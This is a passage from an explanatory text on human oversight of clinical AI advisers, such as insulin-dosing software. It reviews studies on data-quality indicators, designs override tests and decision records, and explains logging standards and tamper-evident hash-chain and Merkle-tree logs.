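Of the 33 people who saw the tags, 29 still used commuting time. Of the other four, two dropped it because of its poor quality and two did not care about commuting. All but one of the 29 understood the tags, so confusion does not explain their choice. They told Price and Shanks that commuting time was too important to leave out, and mentioned petrol prices, traffic and the environment. Several planned to visit the flat and check the journey themselves. Others assumed that the error would be small or said they had no better information.

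Another 13 people did the additive task while thinking aloud. Those who saw tags spent 29% of their time working out the task and choosing which attributes to use, compared with 16% for those who did not. Six of the seven people with tags used commuting time anyway. Two participants repeatedly said that they should not consider it, but then considered it. People can evidently spend time on a quality rating without acting on it, which would explain why a decision might take longer but have the same result.

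Using weak data is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose that true commuting times average 30 minutes with a standard deviation *s*, and that listed times contain random errors with a standard deviation *e*. If both follow a bell-shaped distribution, the best estimate of the true time is:

estimate = 30 + *w* × (listed time − 30), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

With *s* = 15 and *e* = 10, the weight *w* is 0.69, and a listed time of 10 minutes gives an estimate of 16, so the flat is probably still close. With *e* = 30, the weight is only 0.2, and the estimate is 26 minutes, hardly better than average. Both cases call for discounting the listed time rather than discarding it, but the second calls for a much larger discount, and a red light could stand for either case.

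The tags therefore didn't show how wrong the listed time might be, which people needed to know. Wording such as "10 minutes, typical error 10 minutes" would have shown this. For an overseer, the most useful way to present possible error is to show its effect on the proposal. If developers have already run the adviser with low and high values in place of the missing readings, the screen can show "10 to 16 units, depending on the missing night readings". The nurse then sees at once whether the gap matters, without having to translate a completeness score into a dose.

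Instructions can also change how people use a rating. In *Ensuring Positive Impact of Data Quality Metadata*, Shankaranarayanan and Zhu (2014) had 135 students rank digital cameras by features weighted by importance. Some students also received a percentage for the accuracy of each weight and a method for including it in their calculations. These students' top choices differed clearly from the other students' choices, among both experienced and inexperienced participants.

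This shows that people can follow a method someone gives them, but the experiment did not test whether they chose better cameras. In the harder task, with seven cameras and eight features, the ratings also lowered agreement on the top choice among less experienced students. Among those with less work experience, agreement was 52% with the ratings and 76% without. Among those who had owned or used few cameras, it was 59% and 84%. More experienced students showed no significant drop. Everyone with the ratings had the same data and the same method, so their disagreement suggests that some of them made errors or gave up on the method. Lower agreement is not always bad, however, since a group can agree on a wrong answer.

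For the nurse, such a method could be a short rule beside the mark, like "Do not raise the overnight dose until at least 70% of night readings have arrived." Clinical evidence needs to support any rule like this, and a few simple rules are probably safer than a calculation.

None of these participants risked hurting anyone. Price and Shanks suggest that people might use tags more in an emergency department, where the harm from bad data is serious and immediately obvious. They still conclude that the evidence does not justify the cost of tags in general, and they advise organisations to investigate the benefits and costs in their own setting first. That advice also applies to an insulin adviser. Its users differ from students looking for flats, but a hospital can't assume that this difference makes the display more useful.

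### Quality information beside AI advice

People in the tag experiments worked directly from data. An overseer also has a proposal to judge, and information about data quality may change how much they trust the proposal. More trust is an improvement only when the proposal is right, so a study that measures only trust can't show whether displaying data quality helps.

In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) showed 430 people a supposed AI system for recognising emotions in faces. Participants first saw a sample of its training images, with either all the labels correct or half of them wrong. Some then saw the system classify four faces. In one version, it was right about both White faces and wrong about both Black faces.

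Participants who had seen correct labels found the training data more credible, which in turn raised their trust. After they saw biased results, credible training data no longer increased their belief in the system's competence, but it still increased their stated willingness to rely on the system. A good rating for training data may therefore encourage people to follow a system whose faults they have just seen. Participants only answered questions about trust, so the experiment did not measure whether they made correct decisions.

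Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, also described training data to users in four scenarios. The descriptions could affect how people judged a system's trustworthiness and help them assess its fairness. Like Chen and Sundar's label samples, these descriptions concern the model rather than the case at hand, so the same description would appear whether a patient's readings were perfect or the sensor had just failed.

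An uncertainty map changes from case to case. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, gave nine physicians 30 spinal scans on which an AI model had outlined the diseased area. For half of the scans, each physician also saw a coloured map of where the model was unsure. The map did not measure the quality of the scan. With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds.

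These results do not show that the physicians caught more errors, although they look encouraging. The researchers chose ten scans with good outlines, ten with middling ones and ten with poor ones. A useful map should raise trust in the good outlines and lower it in the poor ones, and an average over all thirty scans can't show whether it did. The physicians' ratings of the outlines also rose, from 3.4 to 3.7, although the map did not change the outlines. Faster review could mean that the physicians looked in the right places or that they looked less carefully. The map highlighted the faulty area in four of five scans where the model had clearly failed. This measures the map's accuracy, but Duan and colleagues did not measure how often the physicians acted on the highlighting.

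Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, measured correct decisions. Their participants read transcripts of a 1950s television game in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. After guessing who was truthful in five games, participants saw an AI system's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right in one, two or three of the five games. Only some participants learned this number before making their final choice.

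Participants who did not know the AI's accuracy expected about three correct answers, whatever its real accuracy. With the worst AI, their final answers were 5 percentage points less accurate than their first guesses. Participants who knew that this AI was right in only one of five games switched answers less often (in 14% of games, compared with 22%) and lost no accuracy. With the best AI, participants gained about 10 percentage points whether or not they knew its accuracy.

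The benefit of telling people an adviser's accuracy is not certain. With the worst adviser, people who knew its accuracy finished with 25% correct, compared with 26% for people who didn't know. The uninformed group had started higher, so the evidence for disclosure is the change within each group, not a better final result. Some informed people also still switched to the adviser's answers, even though it was right only a fifth of the time and random guessing would have been right a third of the time.

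The information was also better than any hospital could provide, because it was an exact count for the same cases the participants saw. But it was a single figure for all five games, so participants could not use it to decide which guess to doubt. An indicator of input quality is supposed to help people make that decision.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, published an experiment that included an error in an algorithm's input data. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to judge five decisions on credit applications. Two decisions were correct. In a third, the algorithm had used a debt collection record that did not match the applicant's profile. In the last two, the algorithm's reasoning was faulty because it either relied too heavily on one factor or ignored relevant ones, such as a very high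 income.

Each participant saw the same profiles and decisions, but with one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and averages for past applicants. The second showed only the inputs the algorithm had used and how much each mattered. The third gave both kinds of detail for the inputs used, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The first column of figures below gives the share of people who judged correctly with the full list of data. The other columns give the change from that share, in percentage points.

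| Decision | All data | Inputs used | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong input data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant factors ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

More than nine in ten people caught the input error, but they had the true profile in front of them and only had to compare it with the data the algorithm had used. A nurse rarely knows the true value. She can make a similar comparison if the screen shows the reading the adviser used beside one from a second source, and the experiment gives some reason to think people are good at such comparisons.

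A shorter list helped slightly with the input error, perhaps because there was less to search. The same explanations made people worse at spotting faulty reasoning. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who know a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is sensible. The two reasoning faults are less clear-cut than the input error, since the "right" answer depended on the researchers' simplified model of credit risk. Even so, an explanation that helps people spot one kind of error can make another harder to spot. People given more information about the algorithm's reasoning were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, but their judgments were less accurate overall. Asking nurses whether they like a new display would therefore be a poor way to evaluate it.

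Belton and colleagues varied the explanation and planted only one input error. No participant saw a rating of how reliable the inputs were. Bhattacharya and colleagues rated the adviser, and Duan and colleagues showed the model's uncertainty. None of these experiments shows whether overseers decide correctly more often when they see an indicator of input quality.

### A test an organisation can run

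A hospital can test whether a data quality indicator helps in its own system by showing the indicator for a random half of the decisions and comparing the results. It should run the test in a copy of the system, so that errors planted for the test can't reach a patient. The staff who will use the indicator should take part, under their usual time pressure.

The test starts from adjudicated cases. Developers damage the input of some, for instance by deleting the night readings or inserting another patient's results, and run the adviser again. Experts then judge the new proposal. If it is wrong, it becomes a seeded case, meaning a test proposal with a known error. The test must also include cases where the damage leaves the proposal correct, because otherwise a nurse who rejected every proposal with a red mark would get a perfect score.

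The test also needs wrong proposals with green marks. Developers can create some by adding 30 mg/dL to every sensor reading, an error that most quality checks miss. Others can come from good data that the model handled badly. These cases show whether a green mark makes people less careful.

For each case, half of the nurses should see the indicator and half should not, so that differences between cases do not distort the comparison. Each nurse sees some cases with the indicator and others without it, but no case twice. But a nurse who has just seen several red marks may examine the next patient's data more closely even when the indicator is absent. Showing each nurse the indicator on all cases or on none avoids this but requires more nurses.

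Suppose 40 nurses each decide 60 cases, 30 with the indicator and 30 without, and the results are as follows.

| Data | Proposal | Decisions per version | Overridden without indicator | Overridden with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Wrong | 240 | 40% | 75% |
| Poor | Right | 200 | 10% | 35% |
| Good | Wrong | 160 | 40% | 30% |
| Good | Right | 600 | 10% | 5% |

The hospital should weight these figures by the mix of cases in normal work, because the test contains far more errors. In one quarter, the hypothetical adviser made 200 proposals based on poor data, of which 50 were wrong, and 800 based on good data, of which 32 were wrong. At the override rates from the test, nurses without the indicator would stop 33 wrong doses and needlessly override 92 right ones. With the indicator, they would stop 47 and needlessly override 91. In this example the display is worth having, even though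 nurses would catch only about 10 of the wrong doses based on good data instead of 13.

A different result could look just as good to a manager who counted only overrides. If the indicator raised every override rate by 20 percentage points, nurses would stop 16 more wrong doses but also override 184 more right ones. They would be more suspicious overall but no better at telling wrong doses from right ones.

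The least certain figure in the table is the possible harm from green marks. With 160 decisions in each version, the drop from 40% to 30% is compatible with anything from no effect to a fall of about 20 points. Decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar, which may widen that range. A hospital that worries about false reassurance should include more cases of this kind.

Override rates also don't measure what nurses do after rejecting a proposal. A nurse may replace one wrong dose with another, so experts need to judge the final decision as well. The time the indicator takes also matters. If it adds 15 seconds to each decision, 1,000 proposals will take about four more hours of nursing time.

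A third version of the screen could replace the indicator with a fixed reminder to check the input data. If nurses do equally well with the reminder, the quality scores add nothing beyond it. The hospital can also compare a number with a traffic light, or a mark shown before the proposal with one shown beside it. It should decide before the test which result would justify keeping the display, because with several versions and measures, something will probably look like an improvement by chance.

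A third of the proposals in this test are wrong, compared with about 8% in normal use. People who often see errors are likely to look for them, so the nurses will probably catch a larger share in the test than on the ward. The difference in catch rate between the two versions is more reliable than either rate alone, but it may change once nurses are used to the indicator and most of its marks are green. Repeating the test after a few months, with fewer planted errors, would show whether nurses still pay attention to the indicator.

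## Recording each accept, modify and reject decision

A hospital that runs such a test knows what each nurse saw and did next. In everyday work, it knows this only if the system writes a decision record for every proposal. The hospital has to choose the contents of that record in advance, because it cannot later recover details that the system did not store, such as the colour of a warning light.

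### What glucose results cannot show

DreaMed's Advisor Pro is software that proposes new settings for a patient's insulin pump. Nimri, Battelino and colleagues (2020) tested it in a randomised trial, ADVICE4U, reported in *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system*. The 108 participants were aged 10 to 21, had type 1 diabetes and used pumps. The software worked out the settings for half of them, and physicians did so for the other half. The NextDREAM Consortium (2020), which ran the trial, says the settings were adjusted every three weeks for six months.

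ADVICE4U, a non-inferiority trial, found that the software was not worse than the existing treatment by more than a margin fixed in advance. The review *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports that the software group also had fewer severe adverse events. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a later trial of a different adviser in 149 adults with type 2 diabetes, also found that the software did no worse than senior physicians.

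But ADVICE4U tested the software under doctors' supervision. The University of Ljubljana's *Important discovery in diabetes treatment* explains that a doctor approved the software's settings remotely before they went to patients. Perhaps the settings were so good that the doctors had almost nothing to change, or perhaps most were good and the doctors caught a few dangerous ones. A hospital could reasonably have its doctors spend less time on approvals if they rarely changed anything that mattered, but not if they were preventing harm. Average glucose levels can't distinguish these possibilities, but a record of each proposed setting beside the approved one would help considerably.

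### The fields of a record

Suppose a patient on a hospital ward takes 12 units of basal insulin each evening. Her sensor has missed some night readings, and the adviser proposes 14 units. The nurse talks to the patient and gives 10 units. The complete record might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Record 0412, patient P-2093 | Which case is this? |
| Proposal | Basal insulin tonight: 14 units (current dose 12) | What did the adviser propose? |
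| Input data | Copy of 14 days of sensor readings, up to 20:58 | What data did the proposal rest on? |
| Data quality as displayed | Amber: 62% of night readings received. Newest reading: passed. Fingertip comparison: not checked | What warning did the nurse see? |
| Model confidence as displayed | 91% | Did the screen make the proposal look certain? |
| Versions | Model 3.2, thresholds 7, screen 5.1 | Which version of each part was in use? |
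| Overseer | Staff code N-118, diabetes nurse, may change basal doses | Did this person have the authority to decide? |
| Decision | Modified | What did she decide? |
| Change | 14 to 10 units (−4 units, −29%) | How far did she depart from the proposal? |
| Reason | Code: fact missing from the record. Text: "Woke shaky at 3 a.m. twice this week" | Why did she change it? |
| Times | Displayed 21:02:10, decided 21:03:25 | How long did she have it in front of her? |
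| Action taken | Nurse N-118 gave 10 units at 21:30 | Did the patient receive the dose the nurse chose? |
| Outcome | Link to fingertip test at 03:00: 104 mg/dL | What happened next? |

The nurse's reason explains the rest of the record. Shakiness at night can be a sign of low glucose, and the sensor had missed many of the hours when low readings would have appeared.

Storing a reference to the input data instead of a copy saves space but is risky when the data can change. If delayed readings arrive at midnight, a reviewer who follows the reference will see data that neither the adviser nor the nurse had at 21:02. Fourteen days of sensor readings take up only about 50 kilobytes, so the record can include a copy. For a large scan, a reference is more practical, but it has to point to a version that nobody will overwrite.

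The log also needs to store the quality scores as the nurse saw them. If the hospital has since raised a threshold, a reviewer who recalculates the scores from the saved readings could get amber for a mark that was originally green. The log needs to store the proposal too, because an outside reviewer may be unable to run an old version of the model to reproduce it. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* notes that the details of the Advisor Pro's algorithm are not fully public.

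The two times give an upper limit on how long the nurse spent on the proposal. If she accepted it after two seconds, she can't have examined two weeks of readings. A gap of ten minutes doesn't show that she did examine them, because she may have left the screen open while she helped another patient. The times also need a time zone, because 1:30 a.m. happens twice when the clocks go back in autumn, and a reviewer has to know which one was recorded.

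The action taken needs its own field because it may differ from the decision. In ADVICE4U, patients received the approved settings by text message and programmed their pumps themselves. If a patient mistyped a number or never read the message, the setting in the pump would differ from the approved one in the log. The outcome comes later still, so the system should attach it as a new entry without changing the original.

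### Accepting, overriding and not deciding

Overseers leave many proposals unanswered, and a log has to record these separately from the ones they approved. The table defines seven types of log entry and gives invented counts of each for one quarter.

| Entry | What happened | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The nurse saw the proposal and actively approved it unchanged | 620 |
| Modified | She approved a dose that differed from both the proposal and the current dose | 60 |
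| Rejected | She declined the proposal and kept the current dose | 70 |
| More data requested | She put off the decision until particular data arrived | 50 |
| Expired | The proposal appeared on a screen, but nobody responded in time | 120 |
| Not opened | Nobody brought the proposal up on a screen | 80 |
| Applied by default | The software carried out the proposal because nobody objected | 0 |

A manager could report three different acceptance rates from these counts. Nurses accepted 62% of all proposals and 78% of the 800 they responded to. The rate would be 82% if the software counted a missing response as acceptance. All three are calculated correctly, so a published rate means little unless it is published with its definition.

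A therapist using the Li-Walk gait trainer may ignore a suggestion because she disagrees with it or because she is steadying the patient. A proposal that expires without a response should therefore count as neither an acceptance nor a rejection. The log should also have a category for changes "applied by default". A supervised system should never produce such an entry, so even one would reveal a serious fault.

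An "accept" click can be weak evidence that someone reviewed the recommendation. If the "accept" button is already selected when the window opens, a nurse who presses Enter to clear her screen approves a dose without meaning to. An "accept all" button used at the end of a shift can also record approvals that nobody considered individually. Designers can leave every option unselected by default and have the log identify group approvals.

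The definition of "modified" also excludes changes that leave the patient on the current dose. If the nurse changes the proposed 14 units to 12, the dose the patient already takes, the effect is the same as rejecting the proposal, so the software should log a rejection. It can do this automatically if it stores the current dose with each proposal.

A request for more data differs from a rejection because the overseer has not judged the proposal wrong. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built the option to request more data into a system for overseeing g-AMIE, a medical chatbot that runs on a Google language model. The chatbot interviews a patient by text, under instructions not to give any individual medical advice. It then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.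 An experienced doctor later reads these beside the full transcript. She can edit any part of the note and the message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, each repeated with the chatbot, an early-career doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like the chatbot, the human clinicians had to leave all advice to the overseer. Twenty experienced doctors acted as overseers without knowing who had conducted each interview. They sent the message, edited or not, in 93.3% of the chatbot's cases, 93.3% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases, and 80% of the early-career doctors' cases.

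If overseers could only choose "accept" or "reject", one who wanted to ask the patient another question would have had to record a rejection. Anyone reading the log later might then conclude that the diagnosis was wrong, when the overseer had actually objected that the interview left something out.

A high approval rate is also weak evidence of the quality of the approvals. Independent doctors rated the overseer's decision favourably in only half of the chatbot's cases, and they most often complained that the overseer had not edited the notes appropriately. The patients were actors and the arrangement was new to everyone, and Vedadi and colleagues warn that the study probably understates what clinicians can do.

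For an insulin adviser, a request for more data should name the missing data and a deadline, for example "three more nights of sensor readings, by Friday". The record should link to the proposal that follows. It should also state the dose the patient takes in the meantime, because the patient will spend three more nights on the current dose.

### How large was the change?

If the adviser proposes 10 units and the nurse gives 10.5, she basically agrees with the proposal. If she gives 4, she probably thinks 10 units could harm the patient. A log that records only "modified" makes these two decisions look the same.

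Ordinary disagreement between doctors gives a rough idea of what counts as a small change. In *Adjustment of insulin pump settings in Type 1 diabetes management*, Nimri, Oron and colleagues had 17 physicians from 11 countries recommend changes to patients' pump settings. For basal insulin, the size of the recommended change differed between physicians by about 17% on average. Two competent doctors could therefore easily differ by 5%, the change from 10 to 10.5 units, but a cut from 10 to 4 units is 60%, far above that average. These pump figures may not carry over exactly to injections.

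The log should keep both the original dose and the modified dose, and leave any calculation for later. A change of half a unit is 5% of a 10-unit dose but 50% of a 1-unit dose for a small child, so neither the difference nor the percentage is enough alone. Averages can also mislead, because a nurse who raises ten doses by 6 units and cuts ten others by 6 units has an average change of zero.

In a trial, Unsworth and colleagues compared ABC4D, an adviser that adapts mealtime insulin doses to the user, with an ordinary dose calculator. Adults with type 1 diabetes used each for 12 weeks and decided for themselves whether to follow it. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that they accepted 78.7% of the adviser's mealtime doses and 93.5% of the calculator's. They also cut the adviser's doses by more than the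 calculator's. These cuts show that they thought the adviser's doses were too high, which the acceptance rates alone would not show.

The adviser did not control glucose better than the calculator, and the review suggests that users' lack of trust may have limited its benefit. But the users may have been right to cut the doses. The analysis covered only 33 people, and acceptance rates can't show whether the cuts were justified. Judging that would require a record of each changed dose, the reason for the change and the glucose readings that followed.

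Changes to text are harder to measure than changes to a dose. Vedadi and colleagues asked overseers to rate their own edits on a scale from "definitely not clinically significant" to "definitely clinically significant". On average, they indicated that 40% of the sections needed edits that were probably clinically relevant. Many other edits only shortened the chatbot's notes.

Because the system kept the original text as well as the final notes, independent doctors could also compare the diagnoses before and after editing. They found that editing had improved the diagnoses in 6.7% of the chatbot's cases and made them worse in 21.7%. An override is therefore evidence that the overseer disagreed, but not that the proposal was wrong.

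### Giving a reason

The size of a change does not show why someone made it. A nurse who cuts a dose from 14 units to 10 may distrust the readings, have information about the patient that the system lacks, or think the system's recommended doses are generally too high. Developers can ask her to write the reason in a sentence, ask her to choose it from a list of codes, or not ask for it.

A written reason can contain facts that nobody anticipated, like the patient who woke up shaky. But someone has to read it, and a busy nurse may write only "clinical judgement". Codes are quick to enter and easy to count, although people may pick the first one that looks roughly right, and a list covers only the reasons its designers thought of. Asking for no reason saves time and avoids collecting thoughtless answers, but the reviewer then has to guess the reason from the other fields.

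Suppose entering a code takes 5 seconds and writing a sentence takes 40. For the 130 modified and rejected proposals in the example, codes would take 11 minutes a quarter and sentences would take nearly an hour and a half. Writing a sentence for all 800 of the nurses' decisions would take almost nine hours.

Requiring a reason code only for overrides takes little time, but it makes accepting the quickest way to clear the screen. A nurse who is unsure about a dose at the end of a long shift then has one more reason to accept it, which would strengthen automation bias. Requiring a code after every decision removes the difference in speed and would take about 67 minutes a quarter, though most of the codes for acceptances would probably be uninformative. A hospital could also let an override take effect at once and ask for the reason afterwards, so that the question never delays treatment.

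A short list of codes with an optional sentence is probably the best starting point. The codes should separate problems that need different remedies.

| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Data wrong or missing | Juice on the patient's finger raised the reading |
| Fact missing from the record | The patient woke up shaky at 3 a.m. |
| Data right, proposal wrong | The dose is too large for someone this frail |
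| Practical obstacle | The insulin pen delivers only whole units |
| Patient's choice | The patient does not want to change her dose this week |
| Other | The nurse has to write a sentence |

The most important distinction to record is whether the data or the proposal was wrong. If nurses enter a code for wrong data when they cut a dose because of a faulty sensor, developers can pick out those doses before they retrain the model. The hospital could also require a one-sentence explanation for any change above a set size, such as 30%, since these changes will be few and matter most.

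When overseers modify text, their edits may reveal some of their reasons. Vedadi and colleagues read the overseers' edits, identified common types and used an AI model to sort the rest. The types included shortening the note, removing invented statements and adding advice to escalate the patient's care. Unlike a deleted sentence, a dose changed from 14 to 10 doesn't show what the overseer objected to.

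A stated reason is only the overseer's account of her decision. To check how reliable the codes are, the hospital could interview nurses about a few recent overrides and compare their explanations with the codes they chose. The hospital can use override reasons more systematically when it later reviews the log.

### What the standards and guidelines ask for

ISO and IEC have written a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. National standards bodies voted on a full draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage, and in July Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) still listed it as under development. The German standards body now calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026, without the abbreviation that marks the 2025 version as a draft.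 This suggests that the standard has been published or soon will be, but does not confirm publication, and the German body still lists the European edition as a final draft.

In the 2025 draft, a log entry can include a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. One example of an event is a "user override event". Developers have to choose which events to log according to risk and explain that choice in the technical documentation. They also have to justify the accuracy of the timestamps and specify what happens when the log's memory is overloaded.

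Logging functions must also let people trace how events are connected, where managing risk requires it and the technology permits. A decision record depends on this because its parts come from different places. The adviser produces the proposal, the screen registers the nurse's decision, and the ward's medication system holds the dose she gave. A shared record number can link these parts.

The draft names human oversight as one of three kinds of trigger for logging, alongside normal operation and automated monitoring. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, describes this trigger as interventions by users or operators. Developers who read "interventions" narrowly might log every override but no acceptances. The hospital would then know that nurses had overridden 130 proposals, but not whether the total was 200 or 1,000.

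VDE's summary lists mainly error codes, failed operations and recovery steps as the information to log, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Engineers need these entries to diagnose a fault. The entries would not show whether the nurse had seen an amber warning, so a hospital that wants to study oversight should specify the extra fields itself.

The European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, connects the international text to the record-keeping duty in the EU AI Act. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) sent the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, to its members for comment in May 2026. The draft is useful for decision records because its examples of events include changes in data quality metrics, such as a drop in the share of night readings received, and its definition of an event covers an expected change that does not happen.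 That definition gives developers a basis for logging a proposal that nobody answered.

However, the draft focuses mainly on the system rather than the overseer. It defines traceability under the Act as the ability to reconstruct how the system was working in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could do this without recording the nurse's decision. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where VDE lists the people who verified each result among the log's minimum contents. A separate draft in the European series covers human oversight, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comment on it.

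*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), a guideline for AI in healthcare, comes closer to a decision record. It recommends a log that protects privacy and records the user's main actions, the data used, the AI's predictions, the clinical decisions and any problems. Because the log holds both the prediction and the decision, a reviewer can see when a clinician departed from the AI's advice. The guideline also recommends charts of how people use the tool over time. It rates logging as "recommended" for research tools and "highly recommended" for tools that clinicians will use on patients.

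The guideline's authority comes from expert agreement. The group grew to 117 experts from 50 countries over two years of surveys, written comments and meetings, and fewer than 5% disagreed with any recommendation in the final vote. The vote shows that specialists consider logging sensible, but the group did not test whether it makes care safer. The logging recommendation also doesn't cover what was on the user's screen, how long the user had it open or why they made their decision. A hospital could therefore follow it and still be unable to tell whether a nurse accepted a dose despite an amber warning or never saw one.

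## Keeping the log complete, unaltered and private

Even a record with the right fields can be lost, altered or read by someone without authorization. If a nurse cuts a proposed dose of basal insulin from 14 units to 10, a network fault could lose her record, a technician could later change the 10 to 14, and a curious colleague could look up the patient's glucose. These failures need different remedies, which can conflict. For example, making a log impossible to alter also prevents anyone from removing a patient's data from it.

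### Entries that never reach the log

The adviser should log its decision before it sends a new dose to the ward's medication system, then log a confirmation afterwards. If it crashes after logging the decision, the log will contain a decision without a confirmation, and someone can check what the patient received. If it sent the dose before logging anything, a crash between the two steps would leave a dose that nobody could trace to a decision.

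*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) applies this order to software that coordinates hospital work, such as finding a patient a place in a nursing facility. An AI agent proposes an action, and a separate layer of fixed rules checks it and commits an audit record before carrying anything out. In a bench test with 32 simulated users, adding the entry took about 9 milliseconds of a transaction that lasted about 27 seconds, so saving time is a weak reason to log afterwards. The test used stored patient data, and nobody has yet run the system in live care.

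If the system must write to the log before a dose can go through, no dose can go through while the log is down. That is tolerable for a routine change that can wait until morning. For an urgent dose, the ward needs a backup, such as a paper form, and whoever later types the form into the log should enter both the time of the decision and the time of typing.

Sequence numbers make some losses visible. If the log holds records 0412, 0413 and 0415, then 0414 is missing. This works only if the adviser assigns the number when it creates the proposal. If the log assigns numbers as entries arrive, a proposal that never arrives gets no number and leaves no gap. Sequence numbers also can't reveal a loss at the end of the sequence, because a log that stops at 0415 looks the same whether or not 0416 existed. A daily entry giving the number of proposals created would reveal such a loss.

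The log can also be compared with a record that some other system keeps, such as the insulin pump's history or the ward's medication chart. In the earlier example, nurses approved 680 doses in a quarter (620 unchanged and 60 modified). Suppose the medication system holds 683 doses that came through the adviser. The difference of 3 looks trivial, but matching the records one by one might give this:

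| Result of matching | Number |
|---|---|
| Approval and dose both present | 676 |
| Approval in the log, no dose given | 4 |
| Dose given, no approval in the log | 7 |

There are 11 discrepancies, which partly cancel out in the totals. The seven doses with no logged approval are the most worrying, because either the log lost entries or the doses were given without the nurse's approval.

### Entries that someone changes later

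Permissions stop most people from editing a log, but whoever administers the computer that stores it may still be able to. Write-once storage makes editing harder because it lets people read data many times but record it only once. Cryptography provides a way to detect changes made despite both protections.

It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write this as

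*C*ᵢ = *H*(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ)

where *X*ᵢ is the new entry, *C*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous code, ‖ means "joined to" and *H* is the hash function. The next table follows three entries for the nurse's decision. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | What goes into the hash | Code | Code if entry 2 reads "14 units" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adviser proposes 14 units | Text 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
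| 2 | Nurse approves 10 units | 7c1e + text 2 | b04a | e6f2 |
| 3 | Nurse gives 10 units | b04a + text 3 | 93d5 | 18ab |

Suppose a technician changes entry 2 so that the nurse seems to have approved 14 units. Anyone who recalculates the code for that entry gets e6f2, which doesn't match the stored b04a. The technician could replace b04a with e6f2, but then entry 3 no longer matches, because its code came from b04a. To hide the change, he would have to recalculate every later code.

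Someone who controls the whole log can easily alter an entry and recalculate the chain, leaving it consistent but with a false history. Wu and colleagues checked a chain of 100,000 entries in 656 milliseconds, and recalculating one that long would take a similar time. Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

The remedy is to give a copy of the latest code to someone outside the technician's control. If a neighbouring hospital received 93d5 last night, a rewritten log that ends in 18ab reveals the tampering, as does any later log missing 93d5. The code contains no readable patient data, so it is safe to send. Wu and colleagues require copies to be sent regularly to an outside witness, along with write-once storage and a read-only duplicate for the hospital's own oversight staff. Their system also signs each entry, so a forger would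 need the signing key as well.

A copy protects only the entries made before it, so with a nightly copy, someone could still rewrite the current day's entries before that night's copy is made. Somebody also has to compare the log with the copies. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log nobody examines is not tamper-evident, whatever mathematics it uses. They assume the log's operator may be dishonest and may show different versions to different people, so the people who check it must compare the codes they have received.

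### Proving one entry among a million

Checking an old entry against the latest hash in a chain requires every entry in between, or at least the hash of each one. In a log of a million entries, that is about half a million entries or hashes on average. A Merkle tree reduces the number needed by combining hashes in pairs.

In a log of eight entries, the system hashes each entry, then hashes the eight codes in pairs to get four, the four in pairs to get two, and the two together to get a single code called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and three codes: the one for entry 4, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. The checker hashes entry 3, combines the result with each supplied code in turn, and compares the final code with the root she already holds. The two will differ if anyone has altered entry 3.

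Each time the log doubles in size, the tree gains one level and the proof gains one code. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains about 20 codes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Codes are commonly 32 bytes each, so the proof takes up about 640 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach adapted the tree to a log that keeps growing. Their version can also prove that today's log still contains everything an earlier root covered, which exposes an operator who has gone back to an earlier point and recorded a different history. A self-contained proof in this design may need up to twice as many codes, because it also includes the path to the newest entry. Even so, for a log of 80 million events, their prototype could prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log with about 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

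A single hospital may not need the tree. If the adviser makes 1,000 proposals a quarter and each produces five entries, the log takes five years to reach 100,000 entries. A computer can check a plain chain of that size in under a second. The tree makes more sense for a supplier that logs for hundreds of hospitals. It also suits a checker who shouldn't see other patients' records, because the proof contains the codes for those records but not their contents.

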